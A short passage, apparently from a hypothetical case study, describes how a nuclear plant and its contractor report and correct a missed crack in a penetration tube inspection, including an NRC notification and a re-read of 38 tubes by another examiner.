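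**Reporting and correction.** Plant A notifies the NRC and sends a written report within 60 days. The contractor evaluates the error under Part 21 and informs the other three plants, which ask the NRC whether the re-run makes their examinations valid. All four plants stop using the tool until they have locked the threshold and retrained the analysts. The NRC might well rate the missed crack green, as it did at Shearon Harris.

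The threshold explains only why the second examiner never saw the crack. The first examiner spent 85 minutes on penetration 31 and missed it too, so the licensee also has another examiner re-read the other 38 tubes that the first examiner analysed. That takes 57 hours, and the plant finishes it before restarting the reactor.
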